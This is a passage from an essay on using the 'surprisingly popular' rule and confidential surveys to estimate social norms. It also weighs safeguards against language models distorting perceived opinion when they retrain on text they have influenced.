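People's predictions of each other's answers can also help a group find the right answer to a factual question. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if a majority rejects it. One of its questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, and expect to be outnumbered. If 60% say yes but the average prediction is 75%, "no" has 40% support where people predicted 25%, so the rule correctly selects "no".

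The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It works when a minority has information that others lack and knows the others lack it. Prelec and colleagues caution that its answer can still be wrong if the available evidence is incomplete or misleading.

In the imaginary town, 45% accept tattooed teachers, but residents predict on average that only 25% do, so "acceptable" is surprisingly popular. *Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that the method could apply to almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. It can produce an answer on such topics because it needs no record of correct answers. But on a question of values, unexpected support may come from people who have kept quiet about their views rather than from people who know something the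 others don't. The town's figures show that residents underestimate acceptance by an average of 20 points, but not that the practice is right.

The rule would also select exclusion if 45% of residents privately wanted to keep immigrants out of the town and people thought 25% did. The numbers would be the same whether a minority had moral insight or a prejudice it was ashamed of. Someone who believes in moral facts may be right that a minority sometimes sees them first, as abolitionists did, but couldn't use the rule to tell when that had happened.

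Campaigners could also manipulate the gap by deliberately entering low predictions, which would make their side look surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues suggest truth serum payments to discourage this, because a dishonest prediction would lose money.

### Safeguards when models retrain

Good ratings can lose their effect if each new model also learns from public text that earlier models have influenced. The most direct safeguard is to survey people confidentially before each major release and use the results to correct the model. On the imaginary campus, 70% of students wanted calmer parties, but the model's estimate settled at 47%. Giving a new survey half the weight in each retraining would raise that estimate to 60%, and relying on the survey alone would raise it to 70%.

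The survey has to ask about specific situations. Yao and colleagues used people's answers to a standard questionnaire about general values to predict which values they would put first in a concrete case. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even if we know that a town's residents value tradition, we may know little about how they feel about a tattooed teacher.

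Researchers have already trained models on survey data. In Yao and colleagues' tests, even models adapted to particular cultures matched a community's values less well than a random sample of its members did. Using repeated surveys to keep a model steady between releases appears to have been proposed but not tried. Such surveys can't undo internalisation, and developers would need earlier surveys to detect it.

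Developers could attach a year to each training document, so that a model is more likely to learn that an attitude in old text belongs to 1995 and not to today. Models have room to improve here, because Saha and colleagues found that they often gave similar answers for different years even when the question named the year. No one seems to have tested whether dated training text would reduce errors about misperceived norms.

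Developers can also try to find AI-written text and remove it or give it less weight. By Visokay and colleagues' estimate, about 240 of every 1,000 web pages now contain some AI text. Filtering with a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the others would leave 769 pages, 24 of them with AI text. But it would also remove the complaint of a student who wrote her own view and had a chatbot fix the spelling. Marking such pages is less drastic than deleting them, because developers can then decide how much to trust each use.

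Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss the indirect effect. On the imaginary campus, no AI system wrote any of the posts. The model's error fed back through students who read its report and then kept quiet, so filtering would have left the figure at 47%. In a 2026 simulation of a feedback loop, training models to discount relayed copies of old evidence reduced amplification, but this method has the same limit because students who keep quiet don't produce copies to discount.

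A more ambitious idea is to have the training objective account for the model's influence on people. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that some methods need a mathematical model of how people react, and that estimating one from data introduces further errors. The objective should also target private opinion, since a model rewarded for matching what people say after reading its answers may earn more reward by making people more predictable, as on the imaginary campus.

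A prediction can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. In an example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, school districts predict which pupils will graduate and help those with a low predicted chance. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. Likewise, a chatbot that truthfully says "45% accept this, but people guess 25%" may lead people to raise their guesses. The 25% figure would then be out of date, and an objective that penalised this error would discourage the chatbot from correcting the misperception.

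Their discussion of the bank whose high interest rates cause defaults suggests the simpler objective of predicting defaults at a given rate. Similarly, developers could ask survey participants whether they had consulted a chatbot about the norm, and estimate opinion separately for those who had not. People who avoid chatbots may differ in other ways, so the comparison would be rough. For misperceived norms, all of these objectives are still proposals.

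### The cost of asking, and who is missed

Safeguards that rely on surveys inherit their problems. Gong and colleagues note that polling is becoming more expensive, fewer people respond, and reaching all groups equally is getting harder. Language models could fill in the missing answers at a tiny fraction of the cost, which is one reason for the interest in simulated respondents. But a survey can't correct a model if a similar model supplied the answers. The simulations would also probably be least accurate where surveys most need help, as Gong and colleagues cite findings that models represent minority groups less accurately.

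Yao and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their simulated people resembled adults under 45 more than older adults and, in Singapore, matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

Real surveys are also imprecise for small groups. A group that makes up 1% of the population contributes about ten people to a sample of 1,000, so its margin of error is around 30 percentage points either way. Randomised response and list experiments would widen it further. Developers can recruit extra members of such groups, but this takes money and local trust. Confidentiality is also harder to promise in a small community, where a few details may identify someone.
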